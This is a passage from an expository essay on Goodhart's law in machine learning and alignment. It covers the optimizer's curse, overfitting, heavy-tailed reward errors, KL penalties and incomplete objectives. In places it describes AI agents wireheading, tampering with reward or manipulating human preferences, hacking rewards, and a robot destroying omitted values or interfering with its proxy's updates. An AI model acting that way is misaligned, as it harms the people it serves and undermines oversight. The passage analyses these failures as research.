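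Wireheading is hard to classify as either extremal or causal Goodhart. An agent wireheads when it takes control of its reward signal and stops doing what its designers meant the signal to reward. Demski and Garrabrant consider calling this extremal, because ordinary actions don't involve tampering but the highest-scoring ones do, or causal, because the agent's intervention breaks the link between reward and good behaviour. They leave open that it may be "a fifth" type or something else. By Garrabrant's own test, it seems to be extremal. Causal Goodhart is supposed to go away when one only selects among existing candidates, but selecting policies by reward would still pick out the ones that tamper.

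In the Convergence Analysis scheme, wireheading is most naturally an error of structure, since the designers left out an arrow from the agent's actions straight to the reward. They may have missed an arrow that was always there, or it may have appeared when the agent gained new abilities, or the agent may have created it by tampering. When the scheme translates Garrabrant's terms, it treats a direct arrow to the measure as regressional Goodhart, so wireheading would oddly fall under the mechanism that Garrabrant considers by far the most benign of the four.

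One known remedy supports the causal or structural reading. Demski and Garrabrant compare two agents that have the same reward-issuing box. One tries to get a high output from the box, so it has a reason to hack the box. The other uses the box as it currently works to score the predicted outcomes of its plans, and plans for hacking the box score poorly. The second agent can optimize just as hard as the first, so the improvement comes from how the reward enters its decisions. Even with this design, an agent that is learning its objective from human preferences may find it easier to change those preferences than to satisfy them, for instance by giving people a drug that makes them want nothing but the drug.

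## Selection on noisy measurements and overfitting

Regressional Goodhart is simple enough to work out exactly. Let the proxy M be the goal G plus an independent normal error E, where G and E both have mean zero. Gao and colleagues analysed the case where G and E have equal variance. In that case, for any given value of M, G is on average half of M, because G and E contribute to M in the same way.

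Unequal variances take one more step. Write G as kM + R, and choose k so that the remainder R is uncorrelated with M. This requires k = var(G)/var(M). Because everything is normal, R is then independent of M and averages zero whatever the score. The expected goal for a score of m is therefore

m × var(G) / (var(G) + var(E)).

The table applies this to best-of-n with both variances equal to 1. The last column shows what a developer could achieve by selecting on the goal itself.

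| Candidates (n) | Average proxy score of the winner | Average goal of the winner | Goal with a perfect proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

The gap between proxy and goal grows from 1.1 to 2.3, and the goal grows by as much. The gains slow down because exceptional candidates are rare, which would happen with a perfect proxy too. The noise removes a fixed share of the gain. The winner's goal value is always the value a perfect proxy would give, multiplied by the correlation between proxy and goal, which is 0.71 here.

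That correlation weakens among the candidates that survive selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that with normal errors it falls to zero as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly. In the example above, it is 0.30 within the top 1 per cent of scores and still about 0.19 within the top one in a million. A correlation that low might suggest that further selection is pointless, but it mostly means that the survivors have nearly the same score, so the score can hardly tell them apart. Each extra point of score still brings half a point of goal. (This depends on the errors being normal, and heavier tails can wipe out the gain.)

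Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional Goodhart the most fundamental of the effects and say that it "cannot be avoided". The gap between score and goal is indeed unavoidable, but people can anticipate it.

### The optimizer's curse

This surprise is the optimizer's curse, which Yudkowsky combined with Goodhart's law. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) consider an executive whose analysts recommend an investment with a large expected value. She is sceptical, even though the analysis looks fair. Smith and Winkler show that her scepticism is justified, because the analysts picked this investment for having the highest estimate.

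In their simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three is 0.85 on average, so the chosen option's true value falls short of its estimate by the same amount on average. With 30 options the average shortfall is about 2, according to a textbook passage that Luke Muehlhauser quotes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

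The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options' true values differ, because the best option then depends less on a lucky error to rank first. Smith and Winkler's original figures exaggerated how quickly the curse fades, because their simulation contained an error. *Correction to: “The Optimizer's Curse”* (2007) gives an average disappointment of 0.54, instead of 0.22, when the true values are one standard deviation of error apart. At two standard deviations it is 0.21 instead of 0.05, so the forecast is still inflated even though the analyst picks the best option 92 per cent of the time.

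The statistician Andrew Gelman recalls in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that he and his co-authors independently worked on much the same problem and published "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees" a year later. By his count, other people have cited that paper three times in 20 years.

### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat an estimate as evidence about an option's value, and to combine it with what the analyst believed beforehand. Suppose the analyst expects true values to be normally distributed around a mean m₀ with variance τ², and the estimate V has an error variance of s². The revised estimate is

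m₀ + (V − m₀) × τ²/(τ² + s²).

This is the formula for regressional Goodhart when m₀ is zero. Statisticians call the adjustment shrinkage because it pulls every estimate towards the prior mean.

Shrinkage removes the expected disappointment completely if the analyst's assumptions are right. Each shrunken estimate is the average true value among all cases with the same raw estimates. Her choice depends only on those raw estimates, so it gives her no reason to lower the estimate for the option she chose any further. Ordinary unbiased estimates don't have this property, because they are correct on average for a given true value, which she doesn't know when she decides.

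If all the errors have the same variance, shrinkage multiplies every distance from m₀ by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. In the best-of-1,000 example, shrinkage turns the winning score of 4.6 into a forecast of 2.3, but the same candidate wins. A language model that chose its replies by their shrunken scores would give users the same answers as if it had used the raw scores, and shrinkage would change only how good the developer expects those answers to be.

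When some measurements are noisier than others, the option with the highest measurement may not be the best choice. A commenter under Muehlhauser's article describes ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with a noisy count. One label reads 50 and has almost no noise. The other nine boxes each hold 45 coins, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest reads 60. Someone who picks the box labeled 60 gets five fewer coins than the reliably labeled box holds.

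The commenter knew the answer because they had filled the boxes. Someone who hadn't would need a prior, and the right choice depends on it. The noise has a standard deviation of about 8. If boxes hold 45 coins on average and their contents vary by only 3 or 4, the box marked 50 is the better choice. If the contents vary by more than about 6, the box marked 60 is better, because it could plausibly be unusually full. If boxes hold 50 coins on average, the box marked 60 is better however little the contents vary. Another reader of the article complained that it wasn't obvious which prior to use in practice, and this seems to be the main difficulty.

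Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidates whose goal values have a variance of 1. The proxy's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for half of the candidates and 3 for the other half. The highest raw score almost always belongs to one of the noisy candidates, and its goal value averages only about 1. If the developer first shrinks the scores toward the mean, shrinking the noisier ones more, the winner's goal value averages about 2.7. Reward models are probably less accurate on replies unlike those they trained on. If so, unequal errors are normal, and raw scores favour unfamiliar replies.

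The correction depends on an accurate prior and error model. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that a prior wider than the true spread of values removes only part of the curse. In the best-of-1,000 example, an analyst who believed that the goal had a variance of 4 instead of 1 would forecast 3.7 and get 2.3. The correction would then remove only 40 per cent of the original overstatement.

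Mudd et al. (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, report that their method reduced bias more than existing methods in simulations and in tests at Meta, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong. But adjusting for random noise doesn't correct a systematic error that the analyst left out of the model. For example, if a flattering reply ranks first because a reward model scores flattery too highly, shrinking every score by the same factor won't change that ranking.

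### Overfitting as selection

Training a machine-learning model involves the same kind of selection. Developers want a model with a low expected loss on new data, where the loss is a penalty for mistakes. They can't measure that, so they look for a model with a low average loss on a finite set of training examples. For any model fixed in advance, the training loss equals the expected loss plus a random error that depends on which examples are in the set. Picking the model with the lowest training loss favours models whose random error happens to lower that loss, an effect called overfitting.

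Suppose 1,000 models each guess the results of 100 coin flips at random. Their scores have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so the best will probably get about 66 per cent right. On new flips it will get about 50 per cent. With 10,000 flips the best score would be only about 51.6 per cent, because chance has less effect on a score averaged over more flips.

Learning theory puts limits on how misleading a training score can be. A uniform-convergence bound covers every model in a family at once. If a family contains N models and each gets scored on n independent examples as right or wrong, then on average even the largest amount by which any model's true error exceeds its training error is at most

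√(log N / 2n).

For the coin guessers this gives 19 percentage points, compared with the actual 16.

Most families of models are infinite, so theorists replace log N with some other measure of size. A common choice is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. In *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015), one result limits the average gap between true and training error to

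√(d log(en/d) / 2n)

for a family of VC dimension d, when n is at least d. (Their version keeps the inputs fixed and redraws only the labels.) With d = 10, the limit is 17 percentage points for 1,000 examples and 2.3 points for 100,000.

These limits hold however hard the training procedure searches, because they already allow for the worst choice in the family. They can also rule out serious harm from optimization. If every model's training score is within 2 points of its true score, the model with the best training score can be at most 4 points worse than the best model in the family, so a developer can optimize the proxy as hard as possible without risking a larger loss.

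### How much the choice depends on noise

Russo and Zou's main bound looks at how someone chooses rather than at how many options they have. Suppose an analyst computes many estimates, each with an error whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. She then reports one of them. The average bias in the reported figure is at most

σ√(2I),

where I is the mutual information between the estimates and her choice. This measures, in nats, how much the random values of the estimates tell you about which one she will report. If she chose before seeing the data, I is zero and so is the bias.

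If she reports the highest of m estimates that are all pure noise, I equals log m. For m = 1,000, the limit on the bias is 3.7σ, and the true bias is 3.2σ. If she reports one at random from the top fraction q, I equals log(1/q), which is also the KL divergence produced by keeping only the top fraction q of a model's replies. In this setting, then, the mutual information equals the optimization pressure. The bias can grow no faster than the square root of that pressure, so doubling the limit takes four times as many nats of selection.

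Aouad and colleagues' limit on how much a policy can gain from K nats of optimization pressure, σ√(2K), has the same form as the limit on overstatement. Neither formula can be used to predict whether a developer will get the gain or the overstatement.

Mutual information can be much smaller than the size of the search suggests. Russo and Zou simulated 1,000 estimates, of which only one reflected a real effect. As they made that effect larger, it more often produced the highest estimate, and the bias fell. They also considered a researcher who picks the biological marker with the greatest variance and then reports its average level. In normally distributed data, a sample's average and variance are independent, so this selection adds no bias, however many markers the researcher examined. Selection causes bias when it depends on the same noise that affects the reported figure. For errors with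 heavier tails, *Dependence Measures Bounding the Exploration Bias for General Measurements* (2016) replaces mutual information with other measures.

### Reusing a test set

Developers usually check for overfitting with test data kept out of training. The first time they use it, the noise in the test data has had no influence on the model, so the score is unbiased. But they then change the model, test it again and keep the changes that raised the score. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) explains that standard statistical theory doesn't apply here because it assumes that people choose their analysis independently of the data. The research it reviews shows that limiting how much earlier results reveal about the data limits the bias in later ones.

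If researchers built 1,000 models without seeing any test scores and then picked the one that scored best on 10,000 images, the uniform bound would limit the average overstatement of its accuracy to 1.9 percentage points. The guarantee is weaker when researchers use earlier scores to develop each new model, because they can end up favoring models that fit the noise in that test set.

Reusing test sets seems to have done little harm in practice, at least in image recognition. Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images for standard benchmarks that researchers had been reusing for years. Existing models were less accurate on the new images, but those that did better on the old test generally did better on the new one too, which would be unlikely if the top scores had come mainly from fitting noise in the old test. The researchers found little sign of overfitting from reuse and thought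 the new images were probably slightly harder.

### When fitting the proxy does harm

The selected coin guessers' scores overstate their ability, but selecting them does no harm because all the guessers are equally bad. Overfitting can also satisfy the strongest of the three claims, that further optimization makes results on the true goal worse.

Suppose someone has 100 data points and uses d features to predict an outcome that is pure noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The features are independent standard normal variables unrelated to the outcome. The best possible prediction is always zero, which gives a mean squared error of 1. Ordinary least squares picks the coefficients that best fit the training data. Its average error is 1 − d/100 on the training data and 1 + d/(99 − d) on new data, for d below 99. With more than 100 features, many sets of coefficients fit the training data perfectly.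 If the procedure picks the set with the smallest sum of squares, the average error on new data is 1 + 100/(d − 101), for d above 101.

| Features (d) | Training error | Error on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 2.02 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 11.0 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1.11 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 1.01 |

From 10 features to 90, the proxy keeps improving while the goal gets ten times worse. This can't happen in the simple model of regressional Goodhart, because there the error is independent of the goal. Here the two are related, because large coefficients make a model worse on new data and also allow chance to improve its training score by more. The models whose training scores benefit most from chance therefore often do badly on new data.

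The rows for 1,000 and 10,000 features are harder to fit into the analogy, because these models match every data point exactly, noise included, but do almost no harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe a similar pattern in modern machine learning, where deep neural networks usually perform best when they are very large and fit their training data perfectly. As training loss falls, loss on new data can fall, rise and then fall again, which researchers call double descent. Classical theory did not predict this. For instance, if a family's VC dimension is as large as the number of examples, the bound above allows a gap of 71 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful.

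El-Mhamdi and Hoang count overfitting as an instance of Goodhart's law, though they admit that their analysis doesn't explain it. This classification seems reasonable, but double descent is evidence against the simple view that more pressure on a proxy always ends in harm. A model with zero training error has the best possible proxy score, but it can be terrible or nearly harmless, depending on which of the perfect-scoring models the training procedure produces.

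### More data and wrong targets

Unlike most Goodhart problems, overfitting can also be cured with more data. With 90 features and 100 data points, the error on new data was 11. With 1,000 data points from the same source it would be 1.10, and with 10,000 it would be 1.01. The proxy approaches the goal as the sample grows, because the two differ only by sampling noise.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) distinguishes this estimation error from misspecification, where the objective differs from what the developer wanted. Misspecification would remain even if training succeeded completely. If the people rating a language model's answers prefer confident ones whether or not they are true, a million more ratings from the same people will measure that preference more precisely. Optimizing the more precise measure could lead to more false confidence.

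Held-out data has the same limitation. It exposes overfitting because its noise is independent of the noise in the training data, but if the same raters label both sets, their bias will be in both. A new test on the same subjects would have caught the contractors in Texarkana, who taught pupils the answers to the final test. The English eye hospital that cancelled follow-up appointments would have passed new audits of its waiting times for first appointments, because the target didn't cover the patients who were losing their sight.

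Even with the right objective, extra data helps only if it comes from the situations in which the model needs to perform well. Maier and colleagues mention image classifiers that learn to associate insects with foliage and then fail to recognize insects against other backgrounds. Training on more photographs of insects on leaves would not correct this problem, nor would testing on held-out photographs of the same kind reveal it.

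A reward model can have all of these faults at once. It learns from a finite number of human comparisons, so part of its error is ordinary overfitting. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind reduces that part but not the rest, and a high score on held-out comparisons doesn't show how large the rest is.

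## Heavy-tailed errors and the loss of all gain

With normal errors, selecting harder on a noisy proxy keeps improving the goal, because each extra point of proxy score raises the goal by a fixed fraction of a point on average. This result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error is light-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks at least exponentially as t grows, and heavy-tailed if it shrinks more slowly than any exponential. With heavy-tailed errors, strong selection can erase all the gains from mild selection.

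### What a very high score reveals

Suppose again that the proxy is the goal plus an independent error, and that the goal is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the error has the same distribution, a candidate that scores 20 on the proxy most likely got 10 points from the goal and 10 from the error, because two values of 10 are far more probable than a single value of 20.

Suppose instead that the chance of an error above t is 1/t², for t of 1 or more. An error above 20 then has a chance of 1 in 400. A candidate with 3 points of goal needs an error above 17 to reach the same score, which raises the chance only to 1 in 289, and a goal above 3 has a chance of just 1 in 740. The high score therefore most likely comes from an ordinary goal and a huge error, so the score gives almost no information about the goal.

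The table shows the average goal when a developer keeps only the top-scoring candidates. The normal error has a standard deviation of 1.

| Share kept | Average goal, normal error | Average goal, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 17% | 1.05 | 0.84 |
| 4.6% | 1.48 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 1.88 | 0.20 |
| 0.01% | 2.80 | 0.02 |

With the heavy-tailed error, the average goal value rises and then falls back towards its starting value of zero, so optimizing past the peak does worse than stopping there. As long as the error is independent of the goal, selecting for high scores can lose the whole gain, but on average it can't do worse than a random pick. A candidate with a higher goal value needs a smaller error to pass the threshold, so it is always at least as likely to pass.

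### Which tails lose the gain

El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out several combinations of goal and error, mostly with independent errors. In one, the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential. Exponential errors are memoryless, meaning that the expected excess beyond any point is the same however large the error already is. Past a certain threshold, stricter selection therefore changes only the size of the errors. The average goal value stays at about 0.9 if errors average 0.1 and about 0.58 if they average 1, so the claim that further optimization stops helping holds exactly in this case.

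With a power-law error, where the probability of an error above t falls as a power of t, the average goal rises, drops sharply and ends at 0.5, where it started. During the drop, proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the top candidates. To pass a threshold of 100, a candidate with a goal of 0 needs an error of at least 100, and one with a goal of 1 needs at least 99. If the probability falls as 1/t², errors above any value average twice that value, so the worse candidates that pass average a score of 200 and the better ones 199.

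If both goal and error follow power laws, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. When the goal's tail is heavier, the correlation between proxy and goal among top candidates approaches 1, so the proxy becomes more reliable under strong selection. If the error's tail is heavier by enough, the goal value of the selected candidates eventually falls. In one example, the overall correlation is above 0.9999 and the fall starts only when selection keeps about one candidate in four million, so a long run of good results doesn't rule out a later fall.

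For a bounded goal with small power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that a correlation of 0.99 between proxy and goal doesn't justify selecting more narrowly than the top 14 per cent. Safely keeping only the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. With normal errors, by contrast, selection keeps helping even at a correlation of 0.71.

Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso prove more general results in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. As the threshold rises, the average goal returns to its unoptimized mean if three conditions hold:

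- The error is independent of the goal and subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. When the sum of two such errors is enormous, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it.
- The goal has a finite mean.
- The goal's tail is lighter than the error's by a factor that grows faster than t.

They call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", although the catastrophe is the loss of all gain and not a result worse than the starting point.

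The opposite result requires an error that is independent of the goal and for which exceeding t + 1 becomes vanishingly unlikely compared with exceeding t as t grows. Normal errors satisfy this, but exponential ones don't. If the goal has a finite mean and no upper limit, its average then grows without limit. An earlier forum post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, advised against optimizing too hard if the error is heavy-tailed, but recommended going "full speed ahead" if it is light-tailed. The advice for light-tailed errors is riskier than it sounds, because it relies on independence.

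### Why a KL penalty doesn't prevent this

With light-tailed independent errors, a KL penalty works much as developers hope. The ideal policy multiplies each reply's probability by a factor proportional to exp(score/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. Since the score is the goal plus the error, this factor is proportional to the product of exp(goal/β) and exp(error/β). The goal therefore gets the same boost as it would from a perfect proxy with the same β. For a standard normal goal, the average goal value rises from 0 to 1/β.

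The split works only if exp(error/β) has a finite average. For a heavy-tailed error, the average is infinite at every β, so no ideal policy exists. A policy can achieve an arbitrarily high penalized score by making enormous errors slightly more common.

Take the 1/t² tail again. An error above one million has a chance of 10⁻¹², and such errors average two million. Suppose a new policy raises that chance to 10⁻⁵ and otherwise behaves as before. The mean proxy score rises by about 20, since 10⁻⁵ × 2,000,000 = 20. The KL cost is about

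10⁻⁵ × (log(10⁻⁵/10⁻¹²) − 1) ≈ 0.00015 nats.

Even with β = 1,000, the penalty would be only 0.15. The user would see the same replies as before 99,999 times out of 100,000, so performance on the goal would hardly change. If the error were instead normal with a standard deviation of 1, raising its mean by 20 would require a KL divergence of 200 nats.

This happens because KL divergence depends on the logarithm of a change in probability. To add c to the mean through errors of size t, a policy must make them happen about c/t of the time. The resulting KL divergence is roughly c/t times the log of one over their original probability. With an exponential tail, that log grows in proportion to t, so the divergence doesn't shrink as t grows, but with a heavier tail the log grows more slowly and the divergence falls towards zero.

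The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. In the example, the base policy produces one of these errors about once in a trillion replies, so training that samples replies and scores them would almost never encounter one. *Catastrophic Goodhart* argues that the outcome depends on the dynamics of training, and that the reward and the KL divergence would more likely both keep growing, which could still improve results on the goal. An optimizer wouldn't need to find the reward model's largest errors by chance if it could work out where they are.

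Other measures of distance are more sensitive to rare, large changes. The Rényi divergence of order 2, which averages the probability ratio before taking the logarithm, gives the same change a value of about 4.6 nats. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that a cap on Rényi divergence limits how far the proxy score can rise for a family of heavy-tailed rewards that excludes power laws. Limiting the proxy score doesn't by itself improve the goal. For KL penalties, *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) assumes light-tailed noise in its guarantees and leaves heavy tails to future work.

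### When the error depends on the goal

Independence is a strong assumption. For example, a reward model that overrates confident answers makes larger errors on those answers, which may also be worse than others.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that goal and error are independent in two cases. In one, goal and error are jointly normal and may be correlated. If the goal varies more than the error, the result is the same as with independent normal errors, and the paper calls it "benign". As the threshold rises, the average goal keeps growing in proportion to it, while the correlation between goal and proxy among options above the threshold falls to zero.

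In the other case, the goal's value is never negative and averages 1, the error follows a power law, and large errors occur mainly where the goal's value is close to zero. Selecting for high scores then drives the goal's average value toward zero, which is worse than not optimizing at all. The average falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. At a threshold of 100, it is about 0.0001 if the chance of an error above t is 1/t², but about 0.00000001 if that chance is 1/t⁴.

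That comparison uses the same threshold for both versions, though, and a threshold of 100 is much harder to pass when the tail is lighter. The difference disappears when both versions keep the same share of candidates. Under strong selection, the average goal in each is roughly equal to the share kept, so keeping one candidate in 10,000 gives an average of about 0.0001. The harm comes from the link between large errors and bad outcomes, which Majka and El-Mhamdi built into the example.

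El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an even worse case, in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, but its tail is heavier where the goal is lower. Strong selection then makes the average value of the goal fall without limit. They also simulate a recommendation algorithm whose users develop a taste for whatever it shows them, while the measure incorrectly estimates the strength of this effect. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version that scored best on the measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best available score was 56,539. They don't consider one simple simulation compelling evidence, but it shows a serious failure even though nobody chose a heavy-tailed distribution for the errors.

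Light-tailed errors don't guarantee success either. In an example from *Catastrophic Goodhart*, the goal is standard normal. Candidates with a goal between −1 and 1 get a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all others get no error. A candidate outside that range can score 10 only by having a goal of 10, which is almost impossible, so nearly every very high score belongs to a mediocre candidate with a large positive error. The paper gives the limit of the average goal as 0. It should be 1, because candidates with goals near 1 need the smallest errors to reach a high score, but the average goal stops improving in either case.

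### What "strong" means

El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "strong" Goodhart's law to mean a negative correlation between proxy and goal among the top candidates, whereas Majka and El-Mhamdi use it to mean that the goal goes to its minimum.

| Case | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi | Effect of further optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal goal and error | Very weak | Benign | Keeps helping, but the proxy overstates the gain |
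| Bounded goal, exponential error | Weak | Weak | Stops helping |
| Bounded goal, independent power-law error | Strong | Weak | Destroys the earlier gain |
| Large errors tied to a low goal | Not covered | Strong | Leaves the goal worse than no optimization |
| Heavier error tail at lower goals | Infinite | Strong | Does harm without limit |

Maier and colleagues argue that a strong Goodhart regime is plausibly the default under heavy optimization, but they use the term both for a negative correlation between proxy and goal and for a goal that can fall without limit. A negative correlation among top candidates can arise from independent errors, which erase at most the earlier gain. The unbounded fall comes from an example designed to produce it. Maier and colleagues reason that developers need a limit on optimization because they can't show that their proxy's errors are harmless or find the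 breaking point in advance. This is a case for caution, but the theorems don't establish how common either outcome is.

### The tails of real reward models

Strictly speaking, no deployed reward model can have a heavy-tailed error, because it accepts only texts of limited length. There are finitely many such texts, so the scores have a maximum. *Catastrophic Goodhart* argues that the theorems still matter in practice if the scores get large enough and follow a heavy-tailed distribution up to that point.

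If errors in the 1/t² example could not exceed 100, adding 20 to the mean would take more than 1 nat instead of 0.00015. But bounded scores don't guarantee a good outcome. In Gans's three-reply example, all the scores lay between 0 and 1, and strong selection still gave worse quality than picking a reply at random. Clipping a reward can also introduce a new error. For instance, a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

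*Catastrophic Goodhart* examined the tails of real reward scores, using two open reward models from before 2025 with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one also scored 16,000 short texts written by a chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, and mostly close to normal, though the larger model's results on random tokens were ambiguous. The paper also reports a direct search for text with extreme scores. A policy that produced the best text from that search 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the original policy, but would raise average reward by only about 0.026.

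These tests cover two fairly small models, and 16,000 samples are too few to tell us much about replies that occur once in a million. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. The tests also measured the tail of the score, while the theorems concern the tail of the error. A light-tailed score makes a light-tailed error likely but doesn't guarantee one.

The result is also puzzling, because light-tailed errors that were independent of the goal should have prevented the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues observed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* suggests that the errors weren't independent, though it also allows that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

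Newer measurements suggest that dependence is the more promising explanation. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) used six recent reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model. The problems had checkable answers, so they could compare the scores of correct and incorrect responses. Correct responses scored higher on average, but the scores of incorrect ones were often more spread out.

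That is enough for best-of-n to fail even if both sets of scores are normal. With few samples, the higher average of the correct responses matters most. With many, the winner comes from whichever group has more extreme scores, and eventually it is almost always wrong. Yano and colleagues estimate that the incorrect responses catch up at roughly

n = exp(d²/2s²),

where d is the difference between the averages and s the difference between the standard deviations. If d is 1 and s is 0.25, this is about 3,000 samples. Reducing s to 0.2 raises it to about 270,000, so a small error in estimating the spreads can make a large difference to when a developer should stop. In the real data, accuracy sometimes kept improving and sometimes levelled off or fell. The prediction that it eventually reaches zero depends on the normal curves continuing to fit far beyond the scores anyone has observed.

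In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimated the tail of the scores separately for each of 500 prompts, using 1,024 responses per prompt, and found tails ranging from light to heavy. But they use "heavy" for scores that bunch up near a fixed maximum, so their finding isn't evidence of the unbounded errors in the theorems. In some of their experiments, best-of-n raised the proxy score while accuracy fell, even though the scores had an upper limit.

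## Incomplete objectives pursued by capable agents

A proxy can err systematically by leaving out something people care about, as England's waiting-time targets left out follow-up eye appointments. An omission becomes harmful when the missing item competes with the measured items for money, time or space, because a strong optimizer can then raise its score by taking resources away from the missing item.

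Suppose a clinic divides ten hours between new patients, who get *a* hours, and follow-ups, which get *b* hours. The value of the day's work is ln *a* + ln *b*, so each extra hour on either task is worth less than the one before. The proxy counts only *a*, and the clinic starts with *a* = 2.

| Hours for new patients (a) | Hours for follow-ups (b) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
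| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

Near the start, extra time is worth about four times as much to new patients as to follow-ups, so increasing the proxy also increases the value. At five hours each, extra time is worth the same to both. At a = 8 the value is back to its starting level, and it then falls without limit as b approaches zero. More time always benefits new patients, but the proxy omits the loss to follow-ups. If a rule reserved two hours for follow-ups, maximizing the same proxy would end at a = 8, no worse than the start.

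### When an omission causes unlimited loss

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turns this kind of example into a general model. A state of the world is a list of attributes, and a person's utility rises with each of them. Physical limits prevent all the attributes from being high at once. The person gives a robot a proxy that covers only some of the attributes, and the robot gradually changes the world so that the proxy approaches its highest possible value.

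If this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could take a little more from one of them and use it to raise an attribute included in its objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this outcome may not be a mistake. For instance, if follow-ups were worth almost nothing, the clinic should probably stop offering them.

Unlimited loss depends on two further conditions. One is that, for any level of utility, the possible states with at least that much utility form a compact set. Roughly, states far enough out in any direction are either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns usually have this effect, because each further gain in a counted attribute is eventually worth less than what the robot gives up for it. If an hour for new patients were always worth exactly as much as an hour for follow-ups, the robot could keep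 trading one for the other and do no harm.

The other condition is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. For any level of utility, optimization will end below that level if the attribute's floor is low enough, whichever attributes the proxy covers and whatever algorithm the robot uses. But a worse outcome requires a lower floor, so the loss may be limited in a world with fixed floors. The clinic's loss is unlimited, even though b cannot go below zero, only because the logarithm goes to negative infinity there.

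Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers' proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose the four begin at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a utility of 16. Optimizing the proxy can first raise utility to 20, with every attribute at 5, but it ends at 14.1, with the first two at 7.07 and the others at zero. Utility falls no further because negative well-being uses as much of the limit as positive well-being. The theorem assumes that sacrificing an attribute always frees resources, so the unlimited loss it predicts doesn't apply to this example.

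Including everything that matters in the objective doesn't guarantee balance either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes a restaurant whose objective rises with both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. The objective can still be highest when the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and gives up satisfaction entirely. Whether this happens depends on how the objective weighs the two and which combinations are possible.

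### Two remedies in the same model

One remedy is to make the objective refer to the full state of the world, so that the robot can improve the counted attributes only if it leaves all the others unchanged. Every gain in the proxy is then a real gain, but it has to come from unused resources or from trades among the counted attributes. The clinic has no spare hours, so this robot could do nothing there. The robot would also have to protect things that its designers could not list.

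The other remedy is to keep updating the proxy. This requires an extra assumption, because a robot could destroy a huge amount of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone stopped it. If a robot might do that, switching it off immediately has the best guaranteed outcome. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it sacrifices omitted attributes only as far as doing so raises the proxy.

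At each update, the person chooses the attributes that currently give the most utility per unit of resources. In the clinic, she would count new patients until *a* reaches 5. If the robot got to 6 before she responded, she would switch to counting follow-ups. Small enough steps guarantee improvement until the best omitted attribute is worth as much as the counted ones. Combining both remedies can lead to the best possible state if utility and the physical limits have suitably regular shapes.

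The guarantee requires the robot to change the world slowly compared with how fast people respond, and Wiener worried that fast machines would not. The robot must also not interfere with the updates. The person has to know what matters most at each point, which is difficult if she left well-being out of the objective because she couldn't measure it.

### Proxies that never reverse a preference

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) set a stricter condition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy and a goal "hackable" if the two rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, no change of policy that raises the proxy score can lower the score on the goal.

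In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both of the other rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot cleans each room either completely or not at all. This proxy sometimes gives no credit for an improvement, but it never ranks a worse result above a better one.

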